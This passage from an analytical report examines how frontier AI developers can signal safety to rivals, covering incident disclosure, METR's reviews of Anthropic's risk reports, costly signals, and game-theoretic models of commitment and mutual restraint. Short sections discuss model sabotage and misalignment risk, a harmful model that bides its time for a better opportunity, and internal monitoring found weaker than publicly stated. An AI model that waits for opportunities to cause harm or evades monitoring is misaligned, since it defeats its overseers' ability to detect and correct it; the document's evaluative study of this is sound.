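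The calculation assumes that both kinds of developer notice and disclose every incident, but a careless developer probably wouldn't. The next table keeps the careful developer's chance of a visible incident at 5% and varies the share of the careless developer's incidents that become visible.

| Share of careless developer's incidents that become visible | Chance it is careful after a quiet year | Chance it is careful after a visible incident |
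|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 25% |
| Half | 51% | 40% |
| A third | 50% | 50% |
| A fifth | 49% | 63% |

If only a third of the careless developer's incidents become known, a rival learns nothing from whether an incident is reported. If the share is lower, a report is evidence of care, because only a developer that looks for failures is likely to find them. Anthropic's four cases could be read this way. A rival that only counted incidents would instead take them as evidence of carelessness, and it cannot learn what share of another company's incidents stays hidden.

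A quiet record is stronger evidence against dangers that would show up quickly. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, its confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. In the example above, six quiet weeks would raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.3%. But a model inclined to do serious harm at every opportunity would have had many opportunities in that time. If such a model had only a 30% chance of a quiet six weeks, compared with 95% for a harmless one, a quiet six weeks would raise the probability that the model was harmless from 50% to 76%. The same record would be much weaker evidence against a model that was waiting for a better opportunity.

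### What METR saw inside Anthropic

An outside reviewer can look at evidence that a company won't show its rivals. METR has done this for Anthropic since a 2025 pilot, in which it read redacted and unredacted drafts of a risk report and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation (METR, 2025). These reviews can also change the public report. In May 2026, METR found that one section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and it expected the company to update the public version (METR, 2026).

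One of these reviews, published on October 20, 2026, is the most useful for our question because it compares the private evidence with the public evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm as of July. Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The reviewers relied only on the internal version of the August report and call their review relatively lightweight.

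The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to conclude that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

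A rival with only the public report would therefore have overestimated one of Anthropic's main precautions. It could have been right about the overall risk but wrong about why the risk was low. The reason matters for predicting future risk, because a more capable model with the same monitoring would be more dangerous. The Armstrong model treats the care a team takes and the safety of its system as one number, but METR's finding separates them.

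The review was also out of date in one respect. It appeared 97 days after the date the report covers, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 in the meantime.

Two weeks later, METR published the results of a deeper investigation, for which Anthropic had supplied extensive private data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The public report described the speedup as "not yet" a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also described a speedup above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

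The public wording, "not yet", was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, a possibility that a rival would have had trouble inferring from the public wording.

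Readers, including rival developers, still can't check METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help other AI developers move faster. Even with that evidence, rivals might not have reached a firm conclusion, since METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain.

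In both comparisons, the private evidence was more worrying than the public version. But this is one company's report, and a company that admits reviewers may not be typical, so applying the same correction to every developer's public evidence would be a mistake. A rival doesn't know how large the correction should be for a company that admits no reviewers.

### Cheap statements and costly signals

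A careless company can promise to put safety first as easily as a careful one can, so the promise doesn't change a rival's estimate of how likely the company is to be careful. A signal, including spending on safety, is informative only if a careless company would lose more by sending it than it would gain from being believed.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) use costly signals to ask how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Three of the kinds of cost they distinguish apply easily to companies. A developer incurs a sunk cost when it delays a finished model and permanently loses the revenue. It incurs an installment cost when it keeps running filters that annoy its customers. It ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized if it later breaks its word.

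SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes a published report somewhat more credible than a speech used to be. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, far less than a lead over other frontier developers is worth, so most of the deterrent has to come from damage to the company's reputation.

Observers can also disagree about whether a company made a sacrifice for safety. In October 2026, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticized several of Anthropic's decisions, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied with a list of commercially costly steps Anthropic had taken, including delaying Claude Mythos, applying strict biological filters, supporting export controls on chips and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Amodei conceded that one could suggest an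 ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases.

Biological filters are probably a better signal of safety than support for export controls. Export controls hinder Chinese competitors, so a careless American developer might support them too. A careless developer gains much less from filters that turn away paying customers, although it might still adopt them to avoid lawsuits or a scandal.

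A signal that works today may stop working as the gain from breaking a promise grows. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of reputation and gain 4 units by breaking a safety promise now. A careless developer would keep the promise and look just like a careful one. If it later comes within reach of a decisive lead, the gain might rise to 40, and the loss of reputation would no longer deter it. Patell and Guest also describe a type shift problem, in which the signal was sincere but the people in charge are replaced or change their minds.

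### When a rival warns of danger

A developer that discovers a serious danger might want to warn its competitors so that everyone slows down. But the competitors know that any developer, including the one giving the warning, gains if it keeps its pace while others slow down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) examines this problem with two laboratories. Each has a private early-warning system and decides whether to carry out a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

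The first result is a trap in which each laboratory waits for too high a level of risk before acting, because it fears losing its place in the race. Even a compelling warning then fails to produce a coordinated response. The second is that a laboratory can undermine trust in its evidence by disclosing selectively to make a warning look more severe. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

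Our own calculation shows why "close to" matters. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. The developer will certainly warn about the danger if it is real, but will also warn half the time if it isn't, hoping to slow its competitors.

| Share of false warnings the rival can detect | Chance the danger is real after a warning passes the rival's check |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
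| Half | 31% |
| 90% | 69% |
| All | 100% |

A rival that can detect half of all false warnings still has good reason to doubt the warnings that pass its checks. Most of the improvement comes only when it can detect nearly all false warnings.

Warnings probably work best between developers at a similar level, because a company with an equally capable model can run the same tests and may find the same danger. A company that is a year behind has no such model to test, and it has the most to gain from continuing if the leaders stop. Rivals also can't verify the evidence redacted from METR's November assessment.

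Warnings also depend on a threshold that the developer sets. Anthropic's August report updated the company's threshold for automated AI research. A competitor trying to judge how close Anthropic had come to acting since February would have to account for both that change and the models' progress.

### Evaluators inside laboratories

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier AI company should give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products, according to the proposal as quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks, and in November included such evaluators in an outline for legislation.

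Anthropic has given outside evaluators internal access without waiting for a law to require it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees are working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company won't publish everything instead because some of the information could help people misuse its models and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive.

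A full description of a monitoring system would let competitors judge how good it is, but attackers could also use it to find what the system misses. A company that disclosed its training methods to reassure rivals could speed up those rivals' own development. An evaluator can report a conclusion without revealing the details, provided that rivals trust the evaluator.

Gyges doesn't think they should, objecting that METR isn't independent enough, has too few staff, and has only the authority that Anthropic lets it keep. A bank supervisor, by contrast, doesn't need the bank's permission to stay. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees.

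A law could make access permanent, but it wouldn't supply the staff. In Anthropic's search for incidents, a first scan reduced 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which Anthropic had Claude review. Six people reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would have needed more than 12 years. Evaluators inside the company will probably have to rely on AI for such work too. If they use the developer's own model, they will be relying partly on the system they are checking.

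The terms of publication matter as much as access. Anthropic could veto publication of the October 20 review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that it made no redactions and that their conclusions didn't change during the publication review. But if companies can veto reviews, rivals may see only the ones that companies find acceptable. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Those terms are better for rivals, who at least learn when to be cautious about a conclusion.

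Evaluators could tell a company's rivals more by answering narrow questions, such as whether the company monitors all the agents it uses internally, or whether it has started to use a more capable model than any it has released. The answers would be short and reveal little about how to build such a model. If the same evaluators asked every leading company the same questions each month, competitors would have comparable answers in time to act on them. They would still be relying on the evaluators' access and honesty, and a company might object that even the existence of a stronger internal model is a commercial secret.

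## Public safety commitments that rivals see only imperfectly

Under the commitment result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer has reason to make its caution public, because rivals that believe the commitment also slow down and every developer can end up better off. Real rivals would have to act on late, partial or mistaken evidence of the commitment.

### Why one firm's caution can slow the others

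In the model, each firm splits its resources between speed and safety. A catastrophe hurts every firm, whoever causes it, so a firm can't protect itself by leaving the race. Dziuda says in the summary by UChicago Harris that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts those resources toward speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it comes. They also find a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms it can also make AGI safer, but with many it makes AGI more dangerous.

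A simpler race shows why a rival would slow down. Two firms each have one unit of resources. A firm that spends a share x on speed, against a rival that spends y, wins with probability x/(x + y), and its AI then works safely with probability 1 − x. A firm gets 1 for a safe win and 0 otherwise. If the firms choose at the same time, each spends a third of its resources on speed.

Now one firm commits to spending only 28% on speed, which is the best commitment it can make. A little more speed still raises the rival's chance of winning by about as much as before. But the rival now wins 54% of the time instead of 50%, so it loses more by making its own AI less safe. It therefore cuts its speed spending to about 32%.

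| | Cautious firm's speed share | Rival's speed share | Cautious firm's payoff | Rival's payoff | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33.3% |
| Rival sees the commitment | 28.1% | 31.9% | 0.337 | 0.362 | 30.1% |
| Rival doesn't see it | 28.1% | 33.3% | 0.329 | 0.362 | 30.9% |

The cautious firm gains very little if the rival sees its commitment and loses slightly more if the rival doesn't. With these numbers, the commitment benefits the firm only if the rival has at least a 57% chance of seeing it. The rival gains much more than the cautious firm, so each would prefer the other to commit first.

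In some models, rivals don't always slow down when one laboratory does. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and also have a business that survives if they lose. When one of N laboratories slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times that business. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times the business, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller, the others speed up.

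A large cut has more effect. In the paper's illustrative scenario, three laboratories each use half of their computing power to make AI more capable, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. The table shows what happens when one of them uses less than half.

| Cautious laboratory's research share | Research share of the other two | Risk if only one is cautious | Risk if all three follow the same limit |
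|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

Even when one laboratory almost stops its research, it achieves only 27% of the reduction in risk that a common limit would bring.

These responses all assume that rivals see the commitment, believe it and expect it to last. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a useful commitment must be irreversible and reliably communicated. A company that keeps a rule secret has not communicated it. If the company publishes the rule but can rewrite it next month, the commitment is still reversible, even if every rival reads it and the company is sincere.

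### How a little noise can destroy a commitment

Bagwell (1995) found in *Commitment and observability in games* that the advantage of moving first disappears completely if the second player sees the first player's choice with any error, however small. This result covers pure-strategy equilibria, in which each player settles on a definite plan instead of choosing at random.

A small game shows the reasoning. A leader chooses to be safe or fast, and then a follower chooses between the same two options. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff.

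| | Follower is safe | Follower is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is safe | 5, 5 | 1, 4 |
| Leader is fast | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

If the leader and the follower choose at the same time, the leader goes fast because it gets more that way whatever the follower does. The follower does best by matching the leader, so it also goes fast, and they each get 3. If the follower can see the leader's choice perfectly, the leader knows that the follower will match it, so the leader chooses safety and they each get 5.

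Suppose instead that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice, and the report is wrong 1% of the time.

1. In an equilibrium, each player's expectations about the other are correct. If the leader is always safe, the follower is therefore sure of it.
2. The follower treats any report that the leader went fast as an error, and stays safe.
3. The leader can then go fast without changing the follower's behavior, and gets 6 instead of 5.
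4. A leader that is certain to be safe therefore can't be part of an equilibrium. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium, both go fast and the follower ignores the report.

The same argument holds even with an error rate of one in a million. A more accurate report doesn't help, because a follower who is already certain learns nothing from it.

### Why the commitment may survive

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out random choices. When they allow players to randomize, the game always has an equilibrium close to the commitment outcome if the noise is small.

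In this equilibrium, with an error rate of 10%, the leader is safe about 95% of the time. The follower responds to a good report with safety. After a bad report, there is still a two-thirds chance that the leader was safe, because false alarms about safe leaders are more common than actual speeding. The follower then expects about 3.67 from either choice, so it is willing to randomize. It chooses safety after 57% of bad reports, which makes the leader indifferent too, since the leader expects about 4.83 from either safety or speed.

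The leader loses only 0.17 of the 5 it would get with perfect observation, and both players are safe in about 91% of races. The table gives the same equilibrium for other error rates.

| Error rate | How often the leader is safe | Bad reports the follower overlooks | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.5% | 66% | 4.99 |
| 10% | 94.7% | 57% | 4.83 |
| 20% | 88.9% | 38% | 4.50 |
| 28% | 83.7% | 4% | 3.92 |
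| 30% | Never | Not applicable | 3.00 |

The equilibrium disappears when the error rate exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. Suppose the follower believes every report and matches it. A safe leader then gets 5 − 4ε on average, where ε is the error rate, and a fast one gets 3 + 3ε. These are equal when ε is 2/7. Above that rate, even a trusting follower mistakes safe leaders for fast ones so often that the leader does better by going fast, and the only remaining outcome is the one in which both go fast.

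When the error rate is below 2/7, there is also a third equilibrium, which is much worse for both players than the one near the commitment outcome. At an error rate of 10%, the leader is safe only 18% of the time. The follower goes fast after every bad report and after 39% of good ones, and each player gets a payoff of about 3.18. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of why players would settle on the equilibrium near the commitment outcome. But the equilibrium in which both go fast remains, so two companies that expect each other to go fast could stay in it.

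Randomizing sounds strange for a company. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, suggest a more natural reason why commitments survive. Bagwell's argument requires the follower to have no doubt about what the leader did, which they think is rare in practice.

In the safety game, doubt about the leader can help it keep its commitment. Suppose the error rate is 10% and the follower thinks there is some chance that the leader is a company that always goes fast, whatever it announces. If this chance is above about 5%, the follower responds to a bad report by going fast. An ordinary leader then gets 4.6 from being safe and 3.3 from being fast, so it keeps its commitment without randomizing. This holds until the doubt reaches about 82%, when the follower stops believing good reports. Bagwell's problem therefore affects leaders whom rivals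 trust almost completely, and it is hard to think of an AI company in that position.

The kind of error also matters. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer give an example in which the follower either sees the leader's choice exactly or sees nothing, and the leader doesn't know which. The commitment holds in a pure-strategy equilibrium if the follower sees the choice at least three-quarters of the time. In the safety game, a third of the time is enough, because a leader that goes fast then gets 6 when the follower doesn't see it and 3 when the follower does, for an average of 5. If the follower sees the choice more than half the time, mutual safety is the only equilibrium.

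In this game, a check that is never wrong therefore rules out the race even if it is inconclusive 40% of the time, while a report that always arrives but is wrong 1% of the time leaves an equilibrium in which both developers go fast. This favors evidence that a careful company could not produce by accident. If a developer promises not to release a model above a certain size and then releases one, a rival can't dismiss the release as a false alarm.

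AI races have more than two competitors, which complicates the theory. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) allows for several leaders and followers. It shows that, except in games with unusual payoffs, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfectly observed commitments remains approximately possible when observations are slightly noisy.

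### An experiment with sealed envelopes

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students in Berlin. Their game was about two competing firms, but it gave the leader the same incentives as the safety game. A leader who committed to one action earned 4.80 German marks if the follower went along, while a leader who chose the other action earned 3.20 if the follower matched it. The most tempting outcome for the leader was the 6.40 earned by abandoning the commitment while the follower still went along with it.

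The main sessions had 120 economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers at each of three error rates: 0%, 1% and 10%. Each student played five rounds, each against a new opponent. In the sessions with errors, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips to decide whether the report on the outside would be true. The follower read the report, chose, and only then opened the envelope.

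If people reasoned as Bagwell's equilibrium requires, leaders would have stopped committing as soon as there was any error. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders committed in each round.

| Error rate | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

By the last round, leaders whose followers got slightly unreliable reports committed more often than leaders whose followers got error-free reports. Huck and Müller think that students in the sessions without errors got bored and tried something different. They ran an extra ten-round session at the 10% error rate, with 11 leaders. Three committed in the first round, and nine committed in each of the last three rounds.

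The followers mostly believed the reports. In the sessions with errors, followers received 212 reports that the leader had committed and went against only 16 of them. Leaders learned that commitment worked and used it more. The last-round figures are also close to the mixed equilibrium, in which leaders commit 99% of the time when the error rate is 1% and 90% when it is 10%. But 20 and 11 leaders are too few to distinguish well between that equilibrium and simple trust.

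At the 10% error rate, only 10 of the 31 leaders in the two sessions committed in their first round. That round may be more relevant to AI companies than the last, because a company deciding whether to pause near a dangerous threshold won't have had ten practice rounds against different rivals. The students also knew the exact error rate, and no leader could influence the report. On the other hand, followers in the experiment earned half as much when they went along with a commitment as when both players chose the alternative. In the safety game, the follower gains from mutual caution, so it should need less persuading.

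### When rivals have to pay to look

A rival may be able to learn a developer's true safety level by spending money or effort. This creates a similar problem, because a rival that is sure what it would find has no reason to look. *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly* (Morgan and Várdy, 2005) studies two players who compete for a prize, where the second can pay to observe the first.

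The value of moving first depends on what the second player can pay to observe. If the payment reveals how much effort the first player made, moving first loses all its value, however low the price. The first player always has a single best level of effort, so it never randomizes. The second player can therefore work out that level without paying to see it. Since the second player never looks, the first player can't influence it by choosing a different level.

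If the second player can pay to see how effective the first player's effort was, moving first keeps its full value as long as the price is low enough. Effectiveness depends partly on luck, so the second player can't work it out in advance. Morgan and Várdy compare this to a long jumper who sees how far an opponent jumped but not how hard the opponent tried.

The distinction resembles the one between measuring safety by inputs and by outcomes. A rival that thinks it already knows a company's safety budget has little reason to pay an investigator to confirm it, but it can't deduce from the budget how the company's system behaves. So a developer that wants its caution to affect competitors may do better to make its results, rather than its spending, easy to check. The parallel is loose because the players in the model are trying to win a prize, not avoid a disaster that would hurt both.

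Games with only a few possible choices leave more room for commitment. In the safety game, suppose checking the leader's choice lowers the follower's payoff by 0.1. In one equilibrium, the follower checks a third of the time, the leader is safe 95% of the time, and the leader gets the full payoff of 5. Occasional checks are enough because each one is accurate and the leader can't predict when it will happen.

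Later papers disagree about how widely the negative result applies. *The Fragility of Commitment* extends it to standard models of firms that compete on price or quantity, but also finds that commitment regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational, as the Berlin students were. Pelosse's *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* lets the second player choose how precise a signal to buy, instead of offering only a perfect view or none. If the first player is the favorite, there is an equilibrium with random choices in which moving first keeps all of its value.

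Taken together, the replies make Bagwell's result a weak reason to dismiss safety commitments.

### Pledges that a company can change

Noise played little part in the most important recent failures of safety commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic openly weakened its promise to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Competitors could see both the original promise and the change.

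Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's safety index found in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. That is a reason for caution about their assessment of the damage, but anyone can confirm the changes by comparing the old and new policies.

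Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer would do little good if its competitors carried on. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) makes the same case for the whole industry, since a company can slow only itself. A company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier. The paper also cites Amodei's view that a perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much companies in democracies can slow down, and that the stronger forms of global agreement are unlikely.

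The models support the commercial part of this argument. A firm whose rivals don't respond to its caution does worse than it would in an ordinary race, as the 0.329 in the earlier example shows. But the models don't support the claim in *Who Can Say No?* that a lone pause would leave the world no safer. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, one laboratory's near-stop cuts the risk from 75% to 57%. Even in the simpler race, where the rival doesn't notice the caution, the risk falls from 33.3% to 30.9%. A company could still reasonably decide that this benefit to everyone isn't worth its own loss.

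It is unclear whether competitors ever slowed down because of Anthropic's original promise. If none did, the promise burdened the company without changing anyone else's behavior. If some did, withdrawing it removed a reason for them to stay careful.

In the safety game, a pledge that a company is free to drop has no effect, even if its rival sees it perfectly. Suppose the follower sees the leader choose safety and responds with safety, and the leader can then switch. Switching raises the leader's payoff from 5 to 6. A follower who foresees this goes fast from the start, and both get 3, the same as if the leader had promised nothing. Better monitoring wouldn't help, because the follower already sees the pledge accurately and rightly doubts that it will last.

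A penalty of more than 1 for switching would restore the commitment. Without one, the follower should respond with safety only if it thinks there is at least a two-thirds chance that the leader will keep its word. In July 2026, a company that looked at what had happened to its competitors' pause pledges would have had trouble justifying a figure that high. (If the follower can still react after the leader switches, the leader gains less, and the problem becomes one of repeated play.)

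The temptation to switch can be large. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* calculates that a laboratory in a race of three would accept a month of delay only if it lowered the total hazard, the paper's measure of accumulated danger, by about 0.083. At the pace that would be best for all three together, another month lowers it by only 0.0025. Each laboratory would therefore want to speed up once the others had slowed to that pace, so a voluntary pledge to keep to it wouldn't hold.

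Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It has the same weakness and a narrower aim. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI. It raises the possibility of turning these steps into law, which would make them harder to abandon, but each company would still set its own pace.

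*Who Can Say No?* discusses a more modest first step, in which a laboratory discloses how it governs itself without revealing its capabilities or agreeing to slow down. The first laboratory to do this would risk little, so its disclosure would be only a weak signal of whether it would accept a serious delay.

The commitments AI companies make that are hard to reverse mostly favor speed. For example, Anthropic has deals for about $500 billion of computing power, and *Who Can Say No?* points out that much of that money is committed years ahead. A competitor judging whether Anthropic will slow down can compare those contracts with a pause policy that the company has already rewritten once. The contracts are stronger evidence because Anthropic can't change them without the other parties' agreement.

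## Mutual restraint when cheating is noticed late or misread

A company may still keep a pledge it is free to drop if dropping it would hurt the company. When developers repeatedly choose between being careful and moving faster, each can stay careful as long as its rival does and speed up once it learns that the rival has cheated. This kind of restraint depends on information about the rival, which can arrive late or be wrong.

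### A race in rounds

In the model by Han and colleagues, two developers choose between safe and unsafe work in every round. Safe work has a cost and moves a developer forward one step, while unsafe work has no cost and moves it forward s steps, where s is greater than 1. The two share each round's income in proportion to their speed, and the first to complete all the steps wins a large prize.

An unsafe developer faces two risks. A developer that is unsafe in every round has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it earned, and one that is unsafe half the time has a probability of p/2. In each unsafe round, customers may also find out and refuse the product. The developer then earns nothing that round, and a safe rival gets all the income.

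Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs and tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more. A developer can always be safe, always be unsafe, or use the conditional strategy described earlier, which starts safe and then copies the rival's last move.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the income from each round, and the results depend only on s and p. Payoffs are averages per round, so a prize won s times as fast is worth s times as much. The prize is assumed to be 1.

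1. Two safe developers each expect half the prize, or 1/2. Two unsafe ones each expect (1 − p)s/2. Both do better being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.
2. Imitation may still favor the unsafe strategy. Suppose the two strategies are equally common. The safe one earns 1/2 against its own kind and nothing against an unsafe rival, which always finishes first.
3. The unsafe one earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against its own kind.
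4. Safety therefore spreads only if 1/2 is more than (1 − p) × 3s/2, which means that p is above 1 − 1/(3s).

At s = 1.5, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. If the risk of disaster lies between them, all the developers would be better off acting safely, but imitation leads them to act unsafely. With five developers in each race instead of two, the upper threshold rises to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to contain someone who cuts corners and wins.

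Adding the copying strategy changes neither threshold. When a copier meets an unsafe rival, it advances 1 step in the first round while the rival advances 1.5. After that round the copier has an accurate report of the rival's choice and matches its speed, but it stays half a step behind and loses the whole prize.

### When copying makes a difference

In a long race the prize hardly matters, and developers' payoffs depend mostly on what they earn each round. Han and colleagues use an income of 4 per round and a safety cost of 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each if customers don't find out. When a safe developer meets an unsafe one, the safe developer earns 0.6 and the unsafe one earns 2.4.

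A copier loses only the first round to an unsafe rival, so it does much better than a developer that stays safe throughout. The table shows the risk of disaster above which each strategy tends to displace the always-unsafe one, calculated from the model's formulas with s = 1.5.

| Chance that customers find out, per unsafe round | Risk needed for always-safe to spread | Risk needed for copying to spread |
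|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 25% |
| 10% | 56% | 25% |
| 30% | 34% | 23% |
| 50% | 0% | 17% |

Copying matters most when customers are unlikely to find out about unsafe work. If they often find out, their reaction is enough to deter it without retaliation.

Part of the copier's advantage comes from how the model assigns risk. Against an always-unsafe rival, the copier is also unsafe from the second round on, but the payoff table applies the risk only to the rival. If the risk applied to the copier too, the 25% in the top row would become 50%. Han and colleagues also get 50% in a variant where a disaster ruins both developers. Always-safe needs a risk of about 74% in that variant, so copying still helps, but by less.

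A more serious problem is that the copier in the model sees its rival's last move perfectly, even when the chance of being found out is zero. That chance affects only what the two developers earn, not what they know about each other. In practice, a leak or failed test that alerted a rival would often alert customers as well. Copying is most valuable when the chance of being found out is lowest, which is also when it is hardest to see how a developer would learn what its rival did.

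In long races, when the risk is between 25% and 50%, copying keeps developers acting safely, although they would earn more if they all acted unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that risk-taking should be encouraged in this range. This advice also needs care, because their measure of welfare is the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to anyone else.

A follow-up, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), drops the copying strategy and places only always-safe and always-unsafe developers in networks. Unsafe work becomes much less common when a few developers have far more connections than the rest. No developer reacts to a rival's conduct during a race, but developers still adopt the strategies of higher earners, so they must eventually find out what those strategies were.

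### What people did when they could see the last move

In the July 2026 experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, 338 people played a race of this kind online. The round payoffs were the same as in the long-race example, and the winner got a prize of 100. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Each player saw the rival's previous choice and both players' progress and accumulated risk.

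From the second round on, the rival's last choice was the best predictor of unsafe play. For a player who had just been safe and was level with the rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high after an unsafe move by the rival as after a safe one. That would raise a 50% chance to about 65%. A player's own previous choice added little predictive value beyond the rival's choice and the state of the race.

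This fits the idea that people reciprocate, but Fernández Domingos and Han point out that it doesn't establish cause and effect. The players also always got true reports without delay, so we can't tell from the experiment how much restraint would survive if reports were late, missing or false. And two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones, so players gave up less by retaliating than they would in a race where both sides value mutual caution.

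### How one misreading spreads

Suppose two developers each copy the other's last move. Both start safe, but one mistakes the other's safe move for a fast one and goes fast in the next round. The other sees this and goes fast in the round after, while the first copies the other's earlier safe move. They then take turns going fast. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes the same alternation when one of two copying players makes a mistake.

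The alternation lasts until another error, which may leave both developers safe or both fast. We can calculate the long-run outcome if errors are independent and every report has the same probability ε of being wrong, whether the rival was safe or fast.

1. A developer's move now is its rival's last move, flipped with probability ε. The rival's move was in turn a copy of an earlier one, and so on back to the safe start.
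2. After t rounds, the original safe move has therefore passed through t reports, each of which may have flipped it.
3. The probability that the developer is safe is 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)ᵗ/2.
4. As t grows, the second term shrinks toward zero, and the probability falls to one half.

The long-run result is the same for any error rate between 0 and 1, and more accurate reports only delay it. At an error rate of 5%, each developer is safe 67% of the time after ten rounds and 56% after twenty. At 1%, that figure takes about a hundred rounds to fall to 57%. With two reports per round, the first error comes after about ten rounds on average at 5% and about fifty at 1%.

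If both developers have the leader's payoffs from the earlier safety game, each gets 5 for mutual safety, 3 for mutual speed, 6 for going fast against a safe rival and 1 for being safe against a fast one. In the long run all four combinations are equally common, so each developer averages 3.75 instead of the 5 from constant mutual safety. *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* contains a similar result for a game in which players take turns and sometimes make mistakes. Two copiers scored 104.5 in that game, about halfway between two players who always cooperated (190) and two who never did (10).

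Mutual restraint also depends on which kind of error is more common. If developers read safe rounds as unsafe 2% of the time but miss 20% of the unsafe ones, two copiers are safe about 91% of the time in the long run, because a missed violation ends the retaliation. With false alarms and no misses, both developers would eventually become permanently unsafe. Real AI companies probably miss rivals' violations far more often than they raise false alarms, which helps sustain restraint but also gives each company less reason to fear the consequences of cheating.

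One remedy is tit-for-two-tats, a forgiving strategy that goes fast only after two unsafe moves in a row. *Evolution of strategies in iterated games* reviews the case for it when players make errors. If developers misread 5% of moves, the first mistaken retaliation by either one would come after about 210 rounds instead of ten. A single retaliation also does little damage, since the other developer overlooks it.

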